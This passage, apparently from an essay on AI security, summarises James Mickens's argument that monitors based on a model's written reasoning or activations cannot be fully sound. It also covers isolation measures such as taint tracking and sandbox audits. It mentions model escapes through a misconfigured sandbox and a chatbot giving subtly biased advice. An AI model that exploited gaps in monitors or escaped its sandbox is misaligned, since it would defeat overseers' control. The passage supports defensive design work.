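James Mickens, a computer scientist, argues in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (2026) that some uncertainty will remain however good the tools become. A language model computes with numbers, and translating them into words loses information. A model's written reasoning, or a concept that researchers extract from its activations, may therefore fail to represent how the model thinks. Mickens concludes that security checks based on either "can never be completely sound".

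In computer security, a check is sound if it never passes anything it is supposed to stop. By that standard, a monitor that catches 99.9% of attacks is unsound, though it could still be useful. Mickens's claim is about guarantees, so a low error rate would not refute it. To refute it, someone would have to establish a strict limit on what the translation could leave out. The compact proofs described earlier do something similar for very small networks, but nobody has extended them to a frontier model.

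Mickens recommends isolation that works without anyone having to judge the model's intentions. One method, taint tracking, marks all data that comes from the model and tracks it as programs copy or combine it. An operator could decide in advance, for example, that marked data must never alter payment records, and the system would block any attempt to do so. He also recommends stronger virtualisation, which separates a program from the machine it runs on, and outside audits of how companies configure their sandboxes. He argues that such measures would have limited the damage from recent escapes.

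Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents support the recommendation about sandboxes, because they began when a set-up mistake connected the models to the internet. An outside auditor could have found that mistake without examining the models' activations. Isolation helps less when the harm comes through output that the model is supposed to produce. For example, a rule protecting a bank's records will not stop its chatbot from giving customers subtly biased financial advice. The auditor still has to test the model or read its activations, and accept some chance of error.
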